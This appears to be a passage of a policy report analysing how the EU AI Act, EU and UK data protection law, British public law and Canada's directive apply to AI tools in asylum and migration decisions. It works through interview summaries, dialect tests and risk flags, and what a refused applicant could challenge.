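A provider cannot obtain an exemption just by requiring a person to make the decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. British ministers usually respond to questions about the asylum tools by saying that a caseworker decides every claim, but in the EU that would not be enough to exempt the tools. The official's role can still help a provider show that a tool does only preparatory work for an assessment.

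The distinction between general and case-specific output matters more. The Home Office's search tool could probably qualify for exemption when it summarises how Iran treats converts to Christianity. If it also compared that information with an applicant's statements and suggested which ones to doubt, it would be high-risk.

Risk flags on individuals are high-risk even if an official makes the final assessment, because they determine who faces further checks. A credibility indicator shown to an officer during an interview is also high-risk. Software that calculates average overstay rates for groups falls outside point 7, but it becomes part of a high-risk system if an office uses those averages to flag named travellers.

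The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, says the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December. A July amendment to the Act changed the timetable and simplified registration but left the four conditions as they were.

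### Four tools under the draft rules

The British tools are outside the Act's reach, but they show how it would apply to similar tools in the EU.

| Tool | Probable status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interview summary | Exempt if neutral | It prepares material for the official |
| Translation of a transcript | Exempt | It prepares material for the official |
| Dialect test | High-risk | It suggests an origin that officials use to examine the claim |
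| Removal recommendation | High-risk if the software counts as AI | It singles out a person and can influence detention or return |

Germany's dialect test, DIAS, is the clearest of these cases. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is software that analyses recorded speech to indicate where an applicant probably comes from, which describes DIAS almost exactly. In that example, it is enough that the result helps an official decide which facts to treat as contested or investigate further. DIAS results already shape interviewers' questions, so the German government's argument that they have no value as proof would not exempt the system.

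Software that reads applicants' phones could be exempt or high-risk, depending on what it does. The Commission would exempt a program that lists all the location data on a phone without prioritising any of it, but one that uses the phone to check an applicant's account of their route would be high-risk. Germany's phone reports are harder to classify because they give the countries an applicant called most, and so already select some facts over others.

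A recommendation to detain or remove somebody is much closer to a decision than a summary is. The Commission includes flags that can influence detention and return in point 7, and a flag based on personal data about an individual counts as profiling, so it would not qualify for an exemption. But the Act applies only to AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce an output. The Home Office's enforcement tool, IPIC, applies fixed rules and does not learn from data. The Commission gives one example of a rule-based program that it does not consider an AI system.

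A tool like IPIC might therefore fall outside the Act entirely, without even a duty to document an exemption. Software that recommends detention would then be subject to fewer duties than software that summarises an interview. But the boundary is unsettled. The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists AI technologies for use in approving testing bodies, including expert systems, which can also work from rules that people have written.

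Translation is easier to classify as preparatory, but its exemption is harder to justify. *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk help site, lists translating interview transcripts as a preparatory task. For welfare applications, the Service Desk describes translation as an "unavoidable step" that is not decisive for eligibility. But an unavoidable step can still have a large effect. In the Afghan woman's case, the change from "I" to "we" was reportedly enough to damage her claim.

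Two exempt programs could also create a contradiction together. A translation program might change "I hid in the house" to "we hid in the house" in an applicant's written statement. A second program might then highlight every difference in wording between the statement and the interview. The Commission would exempt this second program as long as it does not label the differences as credibility concerns. Neither program would have evaluated the applicant, but the official would see a highlighted contradiction that she never made.

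The Commission would partly address this by treating programs that form part of a larger system as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. But an office may buy the two programs from different suppliers several years apart. Each supplier could honestly describe its product as preparatory, and the office would have to notice that the combined system was not preparatory.

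An interview summary can be exempt if it neither advises on next steps nor suggests an outcome. It loses the exemption if it assesses credibility, adds something the applicant did not say, or links the applicant's statements to the law. The last restriction could disqualify ordinary summaries. Caseworkers in the British pilot liked being pointed to the basis of the claim, but a line such as "fears persecution because of her religion" already uses one of the legal grounds for refugee status.

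### Neutral by design, wrong in practice

The Act classifies a tool by its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider must classify the tool before anyone uses it, but whether a summary is neutral depends on what the program writes. A provider may sincerely intend neutral summaries, and its program may still write that soldiers arrested an applicant when she said they had arrested her brother.

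The Commission's draft is ambiguous about tools that invent facts by mistake. It denies the exemption to a system that introduces elements missing from the applicant's statements. This may cover only systems designed to do so, such as a program that fills in probable dates, in which case a tool that often invents facts by mistake would stay exempt. If it covers any system that does so in practice, a single invented fact might be enough to lose the exemption, and probably no language model would qualify. A sensible rule between these extremes would need a maximum error rate, which the Commission does not give.

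A provider could measure the rate of invented facts fairly cheaply. Suppose it compares 300 randomly chosen summaries with their transcripts and finds no inventions. If 1 per cent of all summaries contained one, the chance of such a clean result would be

*0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05*

The provider could therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, an office that produced 50,000 summaries a year would put invented facts into 500 files.

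The Act's accuracy duties would push providers towards this kind of test, but they apply only to high-risk systems. The Act therefore does not require a provider that claims the exemption to run the test that would show whether its tool should be exempt. A conscientious provider might run it anyway, and a public body could require it in the contract.

A summary's omissions fit the exemption even less well. In its draft, the Commission exempts a program that organises a case file only if it does not rank documents by importance or leave any out. A summary ranks material by importance and leaves some of it out. The Commission refers in one place to "neutral, non-prioritised summaries", but a program that reduces 50 pages to one must prioritise some of the material. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission classifies a tool that prioritises issues in a live asylum case as high-risk.

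The Commission is more careful about welfare. According to the AI Act Service Desk, software that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision can be exempt because the official must review the relevant information in them. Software that summarises a conversation with a benefit applicant can be exempt if the official was present and can check the result. An English social worker who checks an AI-drafted summary of her own meeting would meet that condition.

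The example of a neutral asylum summary contains no such condition, even though an asylum caseworker may not have held the interview. An official deciding on a benefit could therefore need a closer connection to the original conversation than one deciding whether to return someone to a country where they may face torture. This may be a drafting oversight, since the Commission wrote the examples for each area separately, and it would be easy to correct in the final version.

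### Whether summaries belong in the exemption

The case for some exemption is strong. Without one, a program that finds duplicate attachments in a visa file would be subject to the same requirements as a program that scores applicants' honesty. Compliance costs would discourage small suppliers and delay useful tools. An applicant with an incomplete form benefits if software detects the problem within minutes rather than an official finding it after three months. Heavy rules for approved tools could also lead staff to use ordinary chatbots on their own initiative, as British inspectors found some asylum caseworkers doing.

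Exempt tools remain subject to other laws, including those on data protection and asylum procedure. High-risk status would not guarantee a good summary, because a provider could complete all the required documents and still sell a tool that misses what frightened applicants only imply.

These arguments work well for duplicate detection and much less well for summaries. An official who sees a credibility score knows it is the program's assessment and can ignore it. The same official may read a summary as a record of what the applicant said and have no reason to doubt it. The summary can therefore affect the decision without appearing to be an assessment.

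The European Commission applies similar reasoning to lie detection tools, which it treats as high-risk even when a person makes the final decision, because officials may rely on them too much. The Commission does not explain why officials would rely less on a fluent summary. An exempt tool is supposed to have no effect on the substance of a decision, but nobody has yet shown that asylum summaries meet this condition.

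The EU could classify every summary tool as high-risk, but a conditional exemption would be less demanding. It could require the provider to publish an error rate from a random sample and link each sentence of a summary to the transcript. It could also require the office to keep the original recording and let either the interviewer or the applicant check the summary. A tool that met these conditions would come closer to fitting the "preparatory" label, and an office that found them too burdensome could accept the high-risk duties instead. The Commission could recommend such conditions in its final guidelines. It can also change the conditions in Article 6(3) through a delegated act, a form of binding secondary legislation.

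### Start dates and a closed register

Under the July amendment, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. One reason EU lawmakers gave for the delay was that the technical standards providers use to show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had come out by then.

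If a public authority's high-risk system is already in service when the rules start in December 2027, its provider and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly before then. Germany already uses DIAS, so the later deadline could apply to it. If Germany kept running as many tests as in 2022, it would run about 79,000 between December 2027 and August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining the dialect models would count as a significant design change and end the delay.

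The latest deadline applies to AI components of the EU's large migration and border databases, such as the Visa Information System and Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints. According to the European Commission, components in service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. Because these databases serve authorities in many countries, they are slow to change, but a faulty component could also affect a very large number of people.

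Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights assessments. Public bodies will have to complete these assessments before using high-risk systems, but not before using exempt ones.

The Commission had also proposed to abolish the registration of exempt systems. Lawmakers kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but reduced the information providers must give. In migration, however, registration does little for public accountability, because Article 49 of the Act has providers register these systems in a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access.

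There are reasons to keep some details secret, such as the exact signals a border risk tool uses, but it is harder to see what an applicant could exploit by learning which program an office uses to summarise interviews. As things stand, a refused applicant's lawyer could not look up whether the office had registered its summarising tool as exempt. The AI Act's duty to tell people about high-risk systems would not apply to an exempt tool either, so the lawyer would have to rely on other laws to find out.

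## What data protection law and public law require when a human signs the decision

If the AI Act does not help a refused applicant, they can still turn to data protection law, which gives people rights over information about them, and to public law, the rules by which courts review what the state does. But some of the strongest data protection rights apply only when no person took a real part in the decision, so an official's signature can remove those rights.

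Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Other GDPR rights apply however the decision is made, although national laws can restrict them.

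| Right | Program decides alone | Official decides with a program's help |
|---|---|---|
| To know why the authority uses the data | Yes | Yes |
| To get a copy of the data | Yes | Yes |
| To correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| To an explanation of the program's result | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| To human intervention and to contest the result | Yes | Not guaranteed |

The distinction between fully and partly automated decisions is a poor guide to risk. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, pointed out that many risks of discrimination are similar for both, because officials may rubber-stamp the computer's recommendations.

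### When a score counts as the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling after a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to someone else. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting of each factor secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

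The court held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The effect was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

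The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to give the explanation it held, and the lender usually wouldn't have one to give. Boardman stresses in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. The CJEU added that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, which matters for people who don't know that a program scored them.

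### Whether the ruling reaches officials' tools

The SCHUFA ruling could plausibly apply to a recommendation that officials almost always follow. The Polish job-centre profiles would have been a good candidate, since they limited the help a person could get and clerks almost never changed them. However, Poland abolished them before the ruling. The red rating in Britain's old visa system would have been a weaker candidate, because officials granted nearly half of the applications rated red.

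A high rate of agreement can also overstate a program's influence. Suppose officials refuse 90 of every 100 applicants whom the program flags. If they would refuse 85 of the same 100 without seeing the flag, the flag changes about five decisions, and the officials are mostly responding to weaknesses in the applications that the program also detects. If they would refuse only 40, the flag changes about 50. The Court of Justice relied on the German court's finding about refusals and did not require this comparison. That makes the test easier for applicants to meet, though the test might also cover a tool that changes few decisions.

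The ruling is much harder to apply to an interview summary. A low credit score usually leads to a refusal, but a summary has no low or high value, and officials grant some claims and refuse others after reading one. A summary that omits an arrest may change the outcome of one woman's case even if the tool doesn't play a "determining role" in general. SCHUFA and the lender were also separate organisations. A migration office that runs its own tool both makes the decision and holds the information about how the tool works, so the court's argument about a gap is weaker. But if Article 22 doesn't apply because an official made the decision, the office may still have no duty to explain the tool.

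As of early December 2026, the Court of Justice does not appear to have applied SCHUFA to a decision-support tool used by officials. The Austrian ruling of September 2025 on the job-centre algorithm suggests how a national court might limit SCHUFA. That court accepted the tool because advisers kept full power to decide, whereas SCHUFA depended on what lenders actually did with the score, even though a lender is formally free to ignore it.

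Even if Article 22 covered such a tool, a government could authorise it by passing a law with suitable safeguards. British courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after the United Kingdom left the EU.

### What an explanation has to contain

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The information the credit agency later gave her, however, suggested that her credit was good.

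The CJEU held that people subject to an automated decision have a genuine right to an explanation that enables them to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form the person can understand. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

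This would work well for a risk score. A Dutch parent could learn that the model would not have selected her claim if the childcare centre had been closer to her home, and could then show that the recorded distance was wrong. It would help an asylum applicant less, because no simple change in her data explains why a language model left out one sentence of her interview. She would learn more from comparing the summary with the transcript.

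Another part of the ruling may therefore help her more. The CJEU said that the right to check whether personal data are correct comes from the general right of access, which applies even when a decision is not solely automated. The GDPR's preamble also says that trade secrets should not be used to refuse all information.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

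The Act also relaxed the rule itself. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, describes the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. An organisation that takes a significant decision automatically must tell the person about it, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

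Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as a person's religion, politics, health or sexual orientation. An organisation can use these data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent, or if a contract or law provides a basis and there is a substantial public interest. Most asylum claims involve such data, so the Home Office would have to meet these conditions if a court found that its caseworkers were not meaningfully involved in the decisions.

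The Act does not define "meaningful", but it uses a different test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Parliament presumably meant the general test to require more than an opportunity. If so, an official who could reject a recommendation but never looks at the case is not meaningfully involved. However, ministers can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, to specify what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case, and could either set a demanding standard or declare a brief check sufficient.

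The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, which will inform a statutory code on AI, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* explains that using automation to help make or support a decision does not by itself trigger the special rules. Inside Privacy reports that human involvement must be active rather than token, and that designing the system does not count. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says reviewers must also understand the output and have real authority to override it. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, acknowledges evidence that organisations apply the concept of human involvement inconsistently.

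A British asylum caseworker would probably pass this test because she weighs the claim, can ignore the summary and writes the decision. She could do all of this conscientiously and still believe, because of an error in the summary, that soldiers arrested the applicant when they had arrested the applicant's brother. The test concerns her part in the decision, not the accuracy of the evidence she used, so the special safeguards probably do not apply to asylum summaries.

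LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, notes that many decisions outside the special rules are still subject to human review and transparency duties under wider data protection law or other rules for public bodies.

### The legal opinion on the Home Office's tools

The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson applied these wider rules to the Home Office's summarisation and search tools in a legal opinion for Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. They relied on public information and signed the opinion on 22 February 2026, two months before caseworkers generally began to use the summaries. The group said in *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* that the opinion opens the way to legal challenges by applicants, but no court appears to have ruled on its arguments as of early December 2026.

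**The duty to inquire.** British authorities must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they act, a duty known as *Tameside* after a 1976 ruling. The barristers think this duty is stricter for asylum tools because of what is at stake. In their view, the Home Office has to measure both tools' error rates, bias and effect on the quality of decisions, and then keep monitoring them. It also has to consider alternatives, such as a program that lists the paragraphs in which an applicant mentions torture without rewriting them.

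The 2024 pilots covered only part of this. They measured the share of faulty summaries, but for the search tool the Home Office published users' confidence in its accuracy instead of an error rate. The Home Office could reply that it ran trials with comparison groups, and courts usually give authorities considerable freedom to decide how much inquiry is enough.

**The duty to consider the evidence.** A caseworker must consider everything relevant to the claim, and having a program process it is not enough. If she relies on a summary that leaves out an important fact, her decision may be unlawful. But the barristers concede that "no issue would arise" on this point if she properly considers all the source material.

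Much of the dispute therefore depends on what caseworkers read. The barristers say they could find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material, but they also quote a Home Office reply that refers to a requirement to review the full transcript, which weakens their point. Their better argument is that such a requirement does not prove that caseworkers follow it. They recommend technical measures that make caseworkers open the source material and record each step, which would give a court a record to examine.

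A decision can also be unlawful if it rests on a material error of fact. An applicant can more easily prove that a fact was invented or altered than that a caseworker read carelessly, because the transcript shows what the applicant said and the refusal letter may show what the caseworker believed.

**Notice and a chance to reply.** The barristers go furthest on procedural fairness, arguing that applicants have a right to know whether and how the Home Office is using AI, and to see the summary. They cite rulings including *Eisai v NICE* (2008), in which the Court of Appeal held that NICE, which advises the health service on medicines, had to give a drug company a fully working version of NICE's economic model. That model was central to NICE's advice, but the Home Office calls its summaries an aid, so a court might find that applicants need only be given the reasons for the decision.

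The barristers call the failure to inform applicants "likely to be unlawful". On most other points they speak of risks, or say that they are not satisfied with the public information. They think it unlikely that the AI Playbook, the government's guide to using AI, as a whole binds the department directly. The Home Office's reported confirmation that it did not follow the Playbook's principles, cited by Alsherif and Deen, would therefore help a legal challenge but would probably not be enough to win it. Open Rights Group later went further than the opinion, saying it had found that the failure to follow the Playbook was itself likely to be unlawful.

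**Correcting the data.** A summary of an applicant's interview is her personal data, so she has a right to know why the Home Office processes it, to see it and to have mistakes corrected. British law allows exemptions where applying these rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but the barristers cannot see how that would apply here. Letting an applicant point out that soldiers arrested her brother does seem unlikely to harm immigration control.

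This is one of the opinion's strongest arguments, because she need not prove that the mistake changed the decision. The barristers overstate it slightly when they say any inaccurate summary would breach the rules. The GDPR requires an organisation to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data, so a single mistake is not automatically a breach. Showing the summary to the person who knows what happened looks like a reasonable step.

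**Equality.** Public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had not tried to make sure that its facial recognition software was free of unacceptable bias. The police pointed out that officers checked each match before acting, but the court did not think this was enough. The Home Office could face a similar problem if it relied on caseworkers to correct biased summaries. It assessed the tools' effects on equality for the pilots, but in July 2025 it declined to publish the result. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether it met the duty.

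**The ban on torture.** Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states from sending anyone to a country where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. Authorities must assess that risk independently and rigorously. The barristers think that a program could not lawfully decide asylum claims, but that officials may use one with suitable safeguards, including a robust appeals process. Since a tribunal hears the evidence afresh, an Article 3 argument may be hard to win if the applicant can appeal effectively.

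An inspection might examine some of these points before a court does. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a WIRED report that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year. The inspector would not confirm which topics are being considered. The Home Office told WIRED that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

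### Canada's directive

Canada relies less on the distinction between human and automated decisions. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. A federal department must assess how a system could affect people's rights, health and economic interests, how long the effects would last and whether they could be reversed. The assessment puts the system at one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision and a refusal must come with a meaningful explanation.

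Under this approach, a tool that summarises asylum interviews could face strict duties because a wrong refusal may be irreversible. It would probably trigger none of the special safeguards under the British test, because a caseworker makes the decision.

The difference is smaller in practice. The Canadian immigration department does not apply the assessment duty to software that only sorts applications, such as its study permit tool. The directive also binds departments but gives applicants no new right to sue. In court, people who objected to Chinook still had to show that an officer's decision was unreasonable or unfair.

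### What an applicant would need to know

Suppose the Home Office refuses the woman because her account of her brother's arrest seems inconsistent. Her lawyer would need several facts to show that the AI summary contributed to the refusal.

| Fact | Where the lawyer might find it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A program summarised the interview | The Home Office's file | Nobody tells applicants |
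| What the summary said | A request for her personal data | The answer may come too late, or the department may claim an exemption |
| What she said | The transcript and recording | The English transcript may repeat an interpreter's mistake |
| What the caseworker read | Software logs or notes | The department may not have recorded it |
| Whether the mistake mattered | The refusal letter | The letter may not mention the disputed passage |

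An organisation normally has a month to answer a request for personal data, so the woman would do best to ask soon after her interview, even though she has no reason yet to suspect a problem. If she waits for the refusal, she can still use the summary in her appeal, but she will have missed the chance to correct it before the caseworker decided.

She may not need to prove anything about AI to win her appeal. If the transcript records that soldiers arrested her brother, her lawyer can show it to the tribunal, which can correct the mistake whether a program or a caseworker made it. But a successful appeal would leave the tool in use, and might not reveal that the tool caused the mistake.

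Someone who wants a court to restrict the tool needs evidence from many cases. For a summary, that means error rates and records of whether caseworkers open the transcripts. For a score or recommendation, a challenger relying on SCHUFA would need to know how often officials refuse people who receive the same result. No applicant can find these figures in her own file. The Home Office could supply the first two facts in the table by sending a copy of the summary with every refusal.
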